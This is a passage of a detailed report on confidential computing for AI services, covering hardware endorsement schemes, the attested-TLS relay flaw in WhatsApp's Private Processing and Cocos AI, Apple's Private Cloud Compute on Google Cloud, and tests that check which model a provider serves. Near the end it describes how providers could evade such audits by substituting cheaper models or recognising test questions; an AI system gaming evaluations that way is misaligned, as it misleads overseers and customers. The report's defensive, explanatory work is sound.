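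The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, but someone who has used TEE.fail can. They might combine fresh TPM evidence from a genuine cloud machine with a forged Intel report containing the right hash. To rule this out, the relying party would also need to know which processors are in the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues mention that cloud companies could publish a list of them.

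### Endorsing particular machines

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) relies entirely on a list of that kind. Sakurai published the design in September 2026 while working at Acompany, a Japanese confidential computing company. The design uses the unique identification number that every major TEE processor has, and needs no TPM.

To vouch for a server, an organisation checks the server's attestation or the chip maker's certificate and reads the chip's number from it. The organisation then issues and publishes its own certificate for that number. A relying party carries out the usual attestation, compares the number in that evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate, and refuses the machine if they differ. Sakurai chose the chip's number instead of its attestation key because the key changes with every security update, so the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time.

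This method still works if an attacker has a stolen signing key. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so someone who extracts a key from a chip in a basement can forge reports only under that chip's number, which no careful organisation has endorsed. For the same reason, the method would also reject a Milan chip whose root seed an outsider had extracted by software alone.

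Sakurai's prototype supports Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's forthcoming equivalent, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no hardware was on sale. Checking an endorsement added 5.2 milliseconds to a TDX attestation and 5.5 milliseconds to an SGX one. Issuing a certificate took about 6 to 7 milliseconds. An organisation can revoke a certificate itself, for example when it sells the server, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

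The process is fast because the software does not check who controls the building a chip is in, and leaves that to people. For the experiments, Sakurai issued test certificates for machines rented from Google and Microsoft, and the software could not detect that Acompany did not control the buildings. An endorsement therefore means only that the organisation says the chip is in its care. The design also does not protect against attackers who can physically reach an endorsed server. If a technician extracts a key from one, reports forged with that key will pass everywhere until the organisation notices and revokes the certificate.

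Intel has its own version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The format has no direct way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. When a server changes hands, the operator can reset it to give it a new identity, which makes the old endorsements useless. AMD's alternative key for cloud companies also works as an endorsement, because its certificate names the company.

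The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the similarly named DCEA project, keeps a shared public register that links chips to locations. Its members verify machines by methods including in-person visits and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that the first session covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. This process takes far more work per machine than signing a certificate, but it means that the person vouching for the server is not the one who profits from it.

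| Scheme | Who vouches | What the endorsement identifies | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | Owner of the data centre | The server's TPM | Intel TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The chip | Intel, AMD, Arm |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or someone it appoints | The Intel machine | Intel SGX and TDX |
| AMD's key for cloud companies | AMD | The cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP |
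| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of members | The chip and its location | Intel TDX in the first session |

A large company can also combine such methods, as Apple does with a public ledger of the Google hardware it uses.

### What makes an operator worth endorsing

Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is "only as trustworthy" as its signer, and leave each relying party to decide which signers to accept. A phone app can check the signature, the chip's number, the owner's name and the expiry date in a few milliseconds, but not whether the owner deserves trust, which someone has to decide beforehand.

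Site security is the most obvious criterion, since TEE.fail needs only about 15 minutes with a server. The operator should have guards, locked cages and cameras, and two people should be present whenever anyone opens a machine. A customer can read about these measures and perhaps visit, but a visit proves little about security at other times. Intel's default endorsement lasts five years, and one short lapse in that time could be enough for an attack. Tamper switches like those Apple fits to its servers give more continuous evidence, provided their alarms reach someone outside the operator's control.

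Staff vetting matters because the people best placed to attack a server already have permission to be near it. It is also the criterion that outsiders are least able to verify. An operator can publish its policy on background checks, but privacy law and discretion prevent it from publishing the results, and a check at hiring does not detect a bribe two years later. Splitting the work probably helps more than vetting, because an attacker has to recruit several people if no technician knows which server handles which customer and nobody works alone.

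An audit turns some of this into evidence that a relying party can use. The auditor can inspect the building, compare the list of endorsed chips with the machines on the racks, and sample the records of who opened them. The customer can confirm that the report exists, who signed it and what it covered. A chip list would let the auditor make a specific claim, such as that 1,000 listed chips were in a particular building on a particular date. Apple already has auditors examine some of the controls behind Private Cloud Compute. But an auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to catch someone who attached a device to a server for 15 minutes and then removed it.

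Liability can deter an operator by making the expected loss from an attack larger than the gain. Suppose an operator could earn $10 million from stolen prompts and has a 5% chance of being caught. A cloud company that would lose $1 billion in business if caught faces an expected loss of $50 million, so it should stay honest. A small provider worth $5 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $250,000 and it would still profit from the theft on average. The Ritual author quotes a similar argument from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". A relying party can read the contract and check the operator's size, insurance and legal address. Collecting damages is harder, because the customer must show that the data leaked from that operator's building.

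Reputation also gives little protection if a government secretly orders the operator to cooperate. The Ritual author gives the example of national security letters, which are US demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. An order for records is not an order to hand over signing keys or wire up a server, so the example doesn't show that governments demand that kind of cooperation. The author also suspects that chip makers keep copies of their processors' root keys. Intel did, at least in 2021. Johnson and colleagues write that it stores a copy of each processor's provisioning root key so that it can issue certificates. Anyone with access to that copy could forge a report without touching the machine, so vouching for the building would not prevent the forgery.

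A service may want to send the same work to several endorsed operators so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. This makes results easier to check, because one honest operator can notice if the others return something different, but it also makes prompts more likely to leak. If each operator has a 1% chance of leaking a prompt, sending it to ten of them raises the chance of a leak to almost 10%. For private data, a relying party is better off choosing one or two operators it has good reason to trust and rejecting all others, even those with valid attestations.

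## WhatsApp's Private Processing: proof from one machine, data sent to another

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which prevents its owner, Meta, from running an AI model on them in the ordinary way. Meta built Private Processing to solve this problem. When a user asks for a summary of unread messages or for help with writing, the phone sends the text to a confidential virtual machine in Meta's infrastructure. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes servers with AMD SEV-SNP processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs in confidential mode.

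Much of the design resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute, including an outside relay, which Fastly runs for Meta, and a public log of approved software. Cloudflare keeps Meta's log, while Apple keeps its own. Meta releases the logged programs to eligible researchers but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private.

Meta had two security firms examine the system before launch. NCC Group (2025) began its review in January 2025 and spent 115 person-days on it. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NCC Group found strong privacy protection but warned of critical dependencies and remaining openings for attack. It also reports that Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and that Meta addressed them all before release.

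Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains one of those issues. The server's attestation report originally contained no timestamp and no random value from the phone, so an attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its report and connection keys and impersonated it indefinitely. Requiring a fresh report prevents that replay, but the phone also needs to verify which machine it is connected to.

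### A genuine report on the wrong connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. In its opening exchange, called the handshake, the phone and the server each choose a private number and send the other a public number calculated from it. Each then combines its own private number with the public number it received, which gives both the same secret. They derive their encryption keys from this secret. The server also sends a certificate that links its name to a public key, and signs the exchange with the matching private key.

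*Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to this procedure. The report has to show the phone that a genuine machine runs approved code, and that the encrypted connection ends inside that machine. It can prove that the machine is genuine and its code approved without proving where the connection ends.

Suppose an intruder sits between a phone and a genuine server. In this simplified key exchange, each party raises 5 to the power of its private number, divides the result by 23, and sends the remainder.

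| Party | Private number | Public number |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 6 | 8 |
| Intruder | 15 | 19 |
| Genuine server | 13 | 21 |

The phone sends its public number, 8, and a nonce. The intruder forwards the nonce to the genuine server, receives a signed report containing it, and passes the report to the phone with the intruder's own public number, 19. The phone checks the report and finds a genuine chip, approved software and the right nonce. It then calculates the shared secret from 19⁶, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the intruder gets the same secret from 8¹⁵. The report accurately describes the genuine server, but the phone has encrypted the user's messages with a secret it shares with the intruder.

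This is a *relay* attack. In a *diversion* attack, the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection, but the client meant to reach a different machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS protocol and in a draft internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client cannot check the server's name. The connection could end in a different data centre, according to slides from the FOSDEM (2026) conference. The diverted data still reaches a genuine chip with approved software, so the main danger is that the attacker has physical access to that chip or another way to bypass its protection.

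### Seven ways to tie the report to the connection

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied relay attacks with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet in *Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper accepted by the security conference ESORICS for 2026. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated security property. In the model, the attacker controls the network. ProVerif can find sequences that a human reviewer would miss, but it checks the protocol's design, not the running code.

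Sardar (2026) writes in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that Trail of Bits used no formal methods in its audit of Private Processing and did not find the relay attack. The auditors had considered part of the problem, though. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists the extraction of connection keys as a physical threat.

Software inside the virtual machine can write any value into one field of an AMD or Intel attestation report. The researchers tested four values and three combinations of them to see whether each tied the evidence to the shared secret, to the keys that protect the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the user's data. These three ties are listed from weakest to strongest, and each includes the ones before it.

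Besides Meta's system, they looked at Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform; Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems; and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

| Value in the report | Known use | Strongest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random value from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's earlier design | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed | None |
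| "Early exporter", a value TLS derives during the handshake | None listed | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | None listed | None |
| Nonce and early exporter | None listed | Shared secret |
| Nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, the prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
| Nonce, early exporter and public key | An early draft standard | Shared secret |
| The researchers' proposed replacement | None listed | Handshake keys |

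None of the seven prevented relay attacks. In March, Sardar reported that none reached even the lowest level, but by August Sardar and colleagues had concluded that the three with an early exporter did. They still class those three as vulnerable because the evidence isn't tied to the keys that encrypt the user's data. They doubt that any attestation completed within the handshake can create that tie on its own.

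### What the attacker must already have

The attacker needs to be between the client and the server. In Private Processing, Meta is already there, because its load balancers choose the machine and forward the connection to it. An intruder in Meta's network would have the same position. The system is supposed to keep both of them out.

In the model, an intruder in that position needs nothing more if the report covers only a nonce. If the report also covers the server's public key, the intruder needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. Cocos AI and Meta both generate a new key pair for each connection, so the intruder would have to predict the private key or extract it from the protected machine while the client waits.

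Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor, argues that extracting such a key takes a physical attack if the hardware and software otherwise work as intended. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives other possible causes of key exposure, including faulty software and poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return values that were not random enough while signalling success. The attestation report would not reveal this, because it covers the public key but not how the software generated the private one. The researchers did not show that this fault had exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

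The finding is less alarming than some headlines suggested, because an attacker who can copy a private key out of protected memory can often copy the user's messages too. But the key is only 32 bytes long in the designs that Cocos AI and Meta describe, so a small leak or a predictable random number could reveal it without exposing anything else in memory.

### A vulnerability in Cocos AI

The official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-33697, belongs to Cocos AI, not WhatsApp. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists the affected versions as 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on AMD and Intel hardware. It is easily mistaken for a WhatsApp vulnerability because SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the number alongside Meta's system and Contrast. In August, Sardar and colleagues also listed Meta's system as vulnerable to the same CVE because of its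 similar design.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.5 out of 10, assuming a complex attack by someone with local access. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for several hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison doesn't show much, because TEE.fail, which let researchers forge attestations, has no score.

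Cocos AI's developers accepted the criticism. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that their protocol was secure as long as the private key stayed inside the TEE, but that a design should not depend entirely on one assumption. Users of the old versions had no complete workaround, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026).

Version 0.9.0 changed what the report covers. After the handshake, the client sends a nonce. Each side uses the nonce and the connection's secrets to calculate a value called a TLS exporter, and the server puts a hash of that value and its public key into the report. In the toy example, the phone and the intruder share the secret 2, but if the intruder opens a second connection to the genuine server, the secret there is 7. The genuine server's report would therefore not match the phone's connection, and the phone would reject it. Oina and Miladinovic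 say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that this holds even if the attacker has stolen the private key.

A sound protocol can still be implemented incorrectly. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. In one, the software could accept AMD evidence even when the field meant to tie that evidence to the connection was empty.

### Responses from Meta and other developers

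Meta has strengthened its design. In the October 2026 edition of its white paper, the report covers both a nonce from the phone and a public key generated inside the virtual machine, so an intruder can no longer succeed by forwarding a nonce alone. Sardar and colleagues had already examined an updated specification of this kind in September and still judged it vulnerable, because a leaked private key would defeat it.

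Meta's public log now includes a category for authorised host identities, tied to the certificates of individual AMD chips. If phones accept only listed chips, an attacker can't use a server bought elsewhere and would need the key to leak from one of Meta's own machines.

The Confidential Computing Consortium withdrew its prototype in July. Privasys, another developer, acknowledged the problem that month and moved to attestation after the handshake in September. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast on 29 July, but Sardar and colleagues still considered the product vulnerable in September.

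*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the fault lies in one way of tying attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the evidence supports this view. If the attestation report covers only a nonce, the protocol is flawed. If the report also covers the public key, the protocol is still weaker than necessary, but it fails only if someone else obtains the private key. Ordinary TLS also depends on keeping a private key secret, since anyone with a website's key can impersonate the site. Attested TLS has less need to depend on this, because it can tie the attestation directly to the connection. The empty field in Cocos AI was a fault in the implementation, not the protocol.

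### The SEAT working group

The SEAT working group at the IETF, the internet standards body, is developing a standard for attested TLS. SC Media reports that the group is making formal verification part of its work. One draft that relied on attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July, after the CVE appeared. In September the group still had competing proposals, some combining attestation during the handshake with a further check afterwards and another using only the later check.

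Sardar and colleagues favour the later check alone. They argue that attestation during the handshake adds complexity without a security benefit, particularly since many services need to repeat attestation anyway. Sardar is an author of the proposal they prefer. They say several other participants have reproduced their results, which makes the attack more credible but doesn't settle which design the group should choose.

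When attestation happens after the handshake, a carelessly written client could send private data before the check finishes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a gate on the client that prevents this. The handshake starts normally while the server produces evidence that its public number came from inside the protected machine. The gate holds back the client's data until it has verified that evidence. In the toy example, the phone received 19, but the genuine server could produce evidence only for 21, so the gate would drop the connection.

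An IETF draft on use cases calls for evidence tied to both the connection and an identifier for the machine, and for attestation to supplement ordinary server authentication instead of replacing it. An AI service that protects data from its own operator needs both ties. An intruder can relay a report from an approved machine if the phone checks only that the chip is on an approved list. The phone still needs to check the chip, because a report that belongs to the connection could come from a server in the attacker's possession.

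## Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers: dividing trust among several companies

In June 2026 Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on Google Cloud. The servers there have Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Titan, a security chip that Google designs. Apple's own servers still handle other requests.

Apple built its newest models with Google, using technology from Google's Gemini models. According to Apple, the Google servers handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and operating other software. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". Even if that was the motive, the move addresses an old objection to PCC, that Apple vouched for its own chips, because on Google Cloud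 Apple neither makes the chips nor owns the servers.

### Who is responsible for each layer

Apple has not published a full account of who signs what, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences from how these products normally work.

| Layer | Makes it | Runs it | Signs for it | Checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor, with TDX | Intel | Google | Intel | Apple, through a hardware ledger |
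| GPU | Nvidia | Google | Nvidia | Apple, through a hardware ledger |
| Titan chip | Google | Google | Probably Google | Apple, through a hardware ledger |
| Host software, including the hypervisor | Apple and Google | Google | Probably Apple | Probably the user's device |
| Software inside the confidential virtual machine | Apple | Apple, on Google's servers | Apple | User's device |
| Software on the user's device | Apple | The user | Apple | Outside researchers |

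Apple appears in every row of the table. Its devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, so Google can't substitute its own version without defeating the hardware. This substantially protects users who worry about Google, but it does less for those who worry about Apple. Apple could approve a release that copies prompts, and a public log would make that release visible but would not stop it from running. Nvidia therefore goes too far when it writes that with its technology "no one, not even the system's builders, can look at their data".

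Apple didn't specify in its announcement whether the phone itself checks the evidence from Intel, Nvidia and Titan. The phone could instead rely on another protected machine to check it, as Pixel phones relied on Google's internal checks in 2025. The phone would then depend on that machine's software as well as on the three vendors.

### The added safeguards

A confidential virtual machine is meant to stay safe even if the hypervisor is malicious, so its trusted computing base normally excludes the host's software. Apple instead includes every component, from the firmware and the host operating system to the applications, and requires that researchers be able to inspect all of this software and that nobody be able to log in to a running machine with special privileges. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's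 head of security engineering, described this approach at a conference in June as attestation of both the guest and the host.

Apple has good reason not to rely on TDX alone. In August 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* described flaws in TDX firmware that could let an attacker who controls the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. The flaws affected every TDX virtual machine on Google Cloud, and Google has since updated its servers. To use such a flaw against PCC, an attacker would first have to take over host software that allows no administrator to log in. That restriction also makes it harder to carry out side-channel attacks, in which hostile software on the host infers secrets from clues such as timing. It doesn't protect against someone who attaches a device to the server's memory, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

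Apple and Google jointly developed the host software as open source, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Researchers can therefore read the source code, whereas for much of the original PCC they have to reverse-engineer compiled files. Neither company promises in its announcement that outsiders will be able to rebuild the host software bit for bit.

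Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Outsiders who hold a copy could detect a deleted or altered entry. Apple presents the ledger as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with or swaps a component before it goes into service. If PCC checks each report against the ledger, it should also be able to reject reports forged with keys from a server bought elsewhere, as in TEE.fail.

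The ledger works much like the endorsements in Sakurai's TEE Anchor and, like them, can't reveal whether someone tampers with a machine after it is listed. Apple hasn't explained who inspects a machine before it is listed. An outside observer watches the inspection in Apple's own data centres, but Google controls the data centres that house Google Cloud.

Apple also protects the private keys that match the public keys in the attestation by keeping them in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no input from outside. The software that first reads incoming data is the most exposed to attack, because a malicious request can exploit a bug there, so Apple runs it as an isolated process. Apple also frequently restarts the shared software that runs the model. An attacker who still breaks in may be able to read the requests that pass through, but can't copy the keys out of the separate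 virtual machine's memory and use them elsewhere. Leaked keys were the main remaining weakness that Sardar and colleagues found in attested TLS.

Krstić placed the Google Cloud version at level 3, the highest level on a scale that Apple devised. An ordinary cloud AI service is at level 0. Level 1 requires a sealed environment that outsiders can audit, and level 2 adds public transparency and measures that prevent an operator from singling out a user. Level 3 adds defences against side channels and hardware tampering. The scale is a useful summary of what confidential computing leaves out, but Apple rated its own system.

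### What was in force at launch

Apple introduced the Google Cloud version as a preview and said it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. Apple didn't list which protections were working on the first day, so nobody outside the companies could tell how well early requests were protected.

Some of those requests probably came from ordinary users, not just testers. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud*, reported on 6 July that Apple had begun asking for permission before sending data to Google's servers. The prompt appeared in the upcoming iOS 27 and in iOS 26, the version already on people's phones, where some apps were using Google's servers. Apple doesn't offer this choice for PCC on its own servers.

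Apple has promised to publish all the compiled software and provide research tools. It also plans to give researchers access to live PCC nodes in a special research mode. That would improve on the Virtual Research Environment, which can only simulate a node. An updated security guide was due later in 2026. No update could be found as of early December, although Apple may have revised the guide without announcing it. The audit of PCC's provisioning system that Apple published in 2026 doesn't provide the missing information either, because it covers a period that ended in April, before the launch.

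### How much a second root of trust helps

For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple doesn't name the pairs, but Intel and Google's Titan could form one. Titan sits between the memory that holds a server's start-up firmware and the parts that load it, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. It can therefore attest to the firmware separately from the processor. An attacker who stole an Intel signing key could forge the TDX report but would still need matching evidence from Titan.

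Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating each of the two roots in a given year. If the roots fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared cause defeats both at once, the total rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.2%. That is still much better than 5%, but the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of the total risk. Even if both vendors halved their own risks, the total would fall only to about 1.1%.

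Both roots could plausibly fail together on Google Cloud for several reasons. The most obvious is that Google makes Titan and also has physical access to the Intel and Nvidia chips. If Google as a company wanted the data, it would control one root outright and could attack the other with equipment like that used for TEE.fail. Pairing Intel with Nvidia would avoid relying on a root that Google controls, but Google could still attack the chips physically.

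Vendors can also share designs and code. Google's Titan chips use OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. Google Cloud lists other open-source projects in its security hardware and software, including Caliptra, a root of trust built into other chips, and BoringSSL, a cryptographic library. Open designs let more people look for bugs, but any bug those people miss can affect every vendor that adopts the design. Vendors can share signature algorithms too. If the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affect an algorithm that two vendors use, a forger could imitate both vendors.

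Governments could also undermine this division of trust. InfoQ quotes Sandhu asking what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that would not apply to Apple's own servers. The US government could also put pressure on Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia together, because all four are American companies.

These calculations apply only where an attacker has to defeat both roots. The Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU both work on the unencrypted prompt, so a serious flaw in either can expose it, however many vendors have confirmed the software. If each chip independently has a 5% chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Apple's own chips combine the processor and the GPU, so a prompt processed on them depends on one company's hardware. InfoQ concludes from Apple's rule that compromising a single vendor isn't enough to break the verification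 chain, which may be true of attestation, but attestation doesn't keep a prompt secret once it has arrived.

### OpenPcc: a version that anyone could run

Apple could demand changes to Google's host software because it is a very large customer. Smaller companies need a design that works with hardware they can buy or rent. *OpenPcc* (June 2026) proposes one and compares it with earlier systems. Its main criticism of Apple's original design is that Apple is both the operator and the root of trust. If an insider at Apple or a flaw in its chips defeated the protection, users would have no independent evidence to rely on.

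The paper grades each system on seven properties, using only public material. Three of the systems come from large AI companies.

| Property | What it requires | Apple's original PCC | Google's Private AI Compute | Anthropic's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Only the machine that runs the model can read the prompt | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No data retention | The machine erases a request's data before the reply leaves | Yes | Yes | Partly |
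| Reproducible builds | Anyone can rebuild the running software from its source | Partly | No | No |
| User anonymity | Nothing in a request identifies the user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote attestation | The user can check the machine before sending a prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separation of trust | The operator does not vouch for its own hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-proprietary hardware | Other companies can buy the hardware | No | Partly | Partly |

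The second property covers the KV cache as well as the text of the prompt. The server stores intermediate results in this cache while the model writes a reply, so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token. Earlier research had shown that someone who obtains the cache can reconstruct the prompt from it.

Anthropic's entry is a 2025 white paper, which *OpenPcc* describes as a high-level overview without a working implementation. In the design, a secure enclave holds the data while the model runs, and a loader program outside the enclave communicates with it over a secure channel. Anthropic published no code or compiled software for the design, so the low grades may reflect how little it published more than any fault in the design itself.

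The grades also conflict with the paper's text in two places. The text criticises both Apple and Google for being the operator as well as the root of trust, but the table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. "Partly" would have been a fairer grade, because AMD vouches for the processors that receive requests in Private AI Compute, while the model runs on TPUs whose root of trust is Google's own Titan chip. The text also credits Anthropic's design with remote attestation, but the table gives it no marks for this.

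### How the OpenPcc prototype works

OpenPcc rates itself as fully meeting all seven properties. The prototype runs Meta's Llama-3 8B model on one Nvidia H100, inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX. When the virtual machine starts, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then collects attestation evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service. Intel returns a single signed token that covers both chips and includes a hash of the public key. The customer's software checks Intel's signature, the state of the two chips and the hash, and only then encrypts the prompt with the public key.

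This separates the operator from the company that vouches for the hardware. Google offers its cloud customers a similar separation. For one of its confidential computing products, they can use Intel Trust Authority instead of Google's verifier (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). But this doesn't give the customer two independent roots of trust, because Intel both makes the processor and signs the only token that the customer checks. Anyone who could forge that signature could also invent results for the Nvidia GPU. Apple's rule for PCC is stricter than Google's arrangement.

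The prototype doesn't yet have two of the seven properties. It has no relay to hide the user's internet address, and its virtual machine starts from a standard Debian Linux image that outsiders can't reproduce bit for bit. The paper lists both gaps under future work and describes reproducibly building an entire virtual machine as a problem that nobody has yet solved at production scale.

The customer's checks are also too lenient. They accept machines that Intel rates "OutOfDate", which may include machines with known flaws in the TDX module. This is a poor choice because the system is meant to protect users from the operator, and the operator decides when to install updates. The paper's security analysis assumes that the customer compares measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application, but for the processor, its description of the prototype mentions only the firmware measurement.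 If the prototype checks nothing more, an operator could alter the serving software undetected.

OpenPcc's performance is encouraging, at least for a small model. The researchers compared it with the same service running without protection, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The median increase in the wait for the first token was 6.73%. The largest was 28.9%, for a single request with a very short prompt, where the GPU had little work to do and fixed overhead mattered most. After the first token, the median slowdown was 3.78%.

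A full attestation took about two seconds, but the customer's software can reuse the result until the token expires. Spread over 100 requests, it adds roughly 20 milliseconds to each. With 64 simultaneous requests and the longest prompts, the unprotected model produced about 63 tokens per second for each user when it ran alone, but only 26 behind the prototype's gateway. Most of the slowdown came from the gateway, not from confidentiality. This slow baseline makes the overhead of protection look small, and the percentages would probably be worse against a faster service.

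The prototype also can't serve the largest models, because its token describes one processor and one GPU. The paper leaves open how a single attestation should describe a model spread over many GPUs.

### Knowing the code and knowing that it is correct

With a reproducible build, a researcher who reads the published source code can be fairly sure that an attested server loaded the same program. But the researcher also has to trust the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, because a compromised compiler could insert the same backdoor for everyone who uses it.

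A server can run exactly the published code and still have serious bugs. A perfect rebuild of PCC would have reproduced the empty validation function behind the flaw that Drinor found. Someone has to read the code to find such flaws, and a complete AI service has far more code than a few people can read carefully.

*Formal verification* replaces some of that reading with mathematical proof. Someone writes a proof that the program has a precisely stated property, and a computer checks every step. Suppose a program copies each incoming message into a 4,096-byte space without checking the message's length. Tests with messages of up to 4,000 bytes will pass, but a message of 4,097 bytes overwrites neighbouring memory. A proof that this never happens has to cover every permitted length, so nobody can complete it until someone fixes the program.

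A proof covers only the property and conditions its author states. For example, a proof that a program can't overwrite neighbouring memory while handling one request at a time would not automatically apply to an AI server that handles many requests at once.

Proving that a program is free of memory errors also doesn't prove that it protects privacy, because the program can still be written to save every prompt to disk. To support a promise of zero data retention, someone would have to define where a prompt may go and prove that the software sends it nowhere else. A customer would then need a reproducible build and an attestation to know that the server runs the proven version.

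## PAL*M: from proof of what ran to claims about a model

Most of a language model is a file of weights, and a customer can use a hash to check which file a server loaded. A matching hash doesn't show whether the model gives accurate medical answers, refuses dangerous requests or was trained only on licensed data. Proving the serving software correct doesn't answer these questions either, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like code.

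In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme for backing up such claims. They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. They suggested, for example, using attestation to show that a cloud service wasn't cutting costs by running a weaker model than it advertised. TEEs existed only on general-purpose hardware at the time, so they also recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips. Nvidia's confidential GPUs now provide such features.

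### Checking which model answers

The simplest claim about a model is that it is the one advertised, and even this is sometimes doubtful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resale services that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't sell them. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints from three popular services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its answers to chosen questions. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Such results support the suspicion that a reseller has substituted another model, but they don't prove it.

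A provider that wants to avoid detection can make the test much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a *quantized* version, which stores each weight less precisely and is cheaper to run. The classifiers did no better than guessing. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the real model.

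*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer method that works better against partial substitution. The auditor runs the advertised model and scores each of the service's replies by how surprising it would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first removes that shift. It then counts the replies whose scores still look out of place.

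An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in fees, and a few minutes on the auditor's own GPU. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of the replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method never detected that substitution when it affected 10% of replies, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The method needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

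*AgentProv* (2026) describes a different test for AI agents, which act by calling software tools. The test compares an agent's choices of tool with those of the advertised model, and it rejected all 630 substitutions tested. But *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that no test of replies can catch a provider that overstates how many tokens it processed, because the reply is the same either way.

Cai and colleagues conclude that TEEs offer the strongest check. Inside a TEE, the server can hash the weights it loads and sign the result, so the customer doesn't have to guess which model ran from the text it produced. In their test on an H100, using a TEE reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But the check works only if the provider adopts it, the serving software is open and someone publishes the model's hash. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that neither Google's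 Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered TEE-protected replies through its developer interface.

### How PAL\*M attests a property

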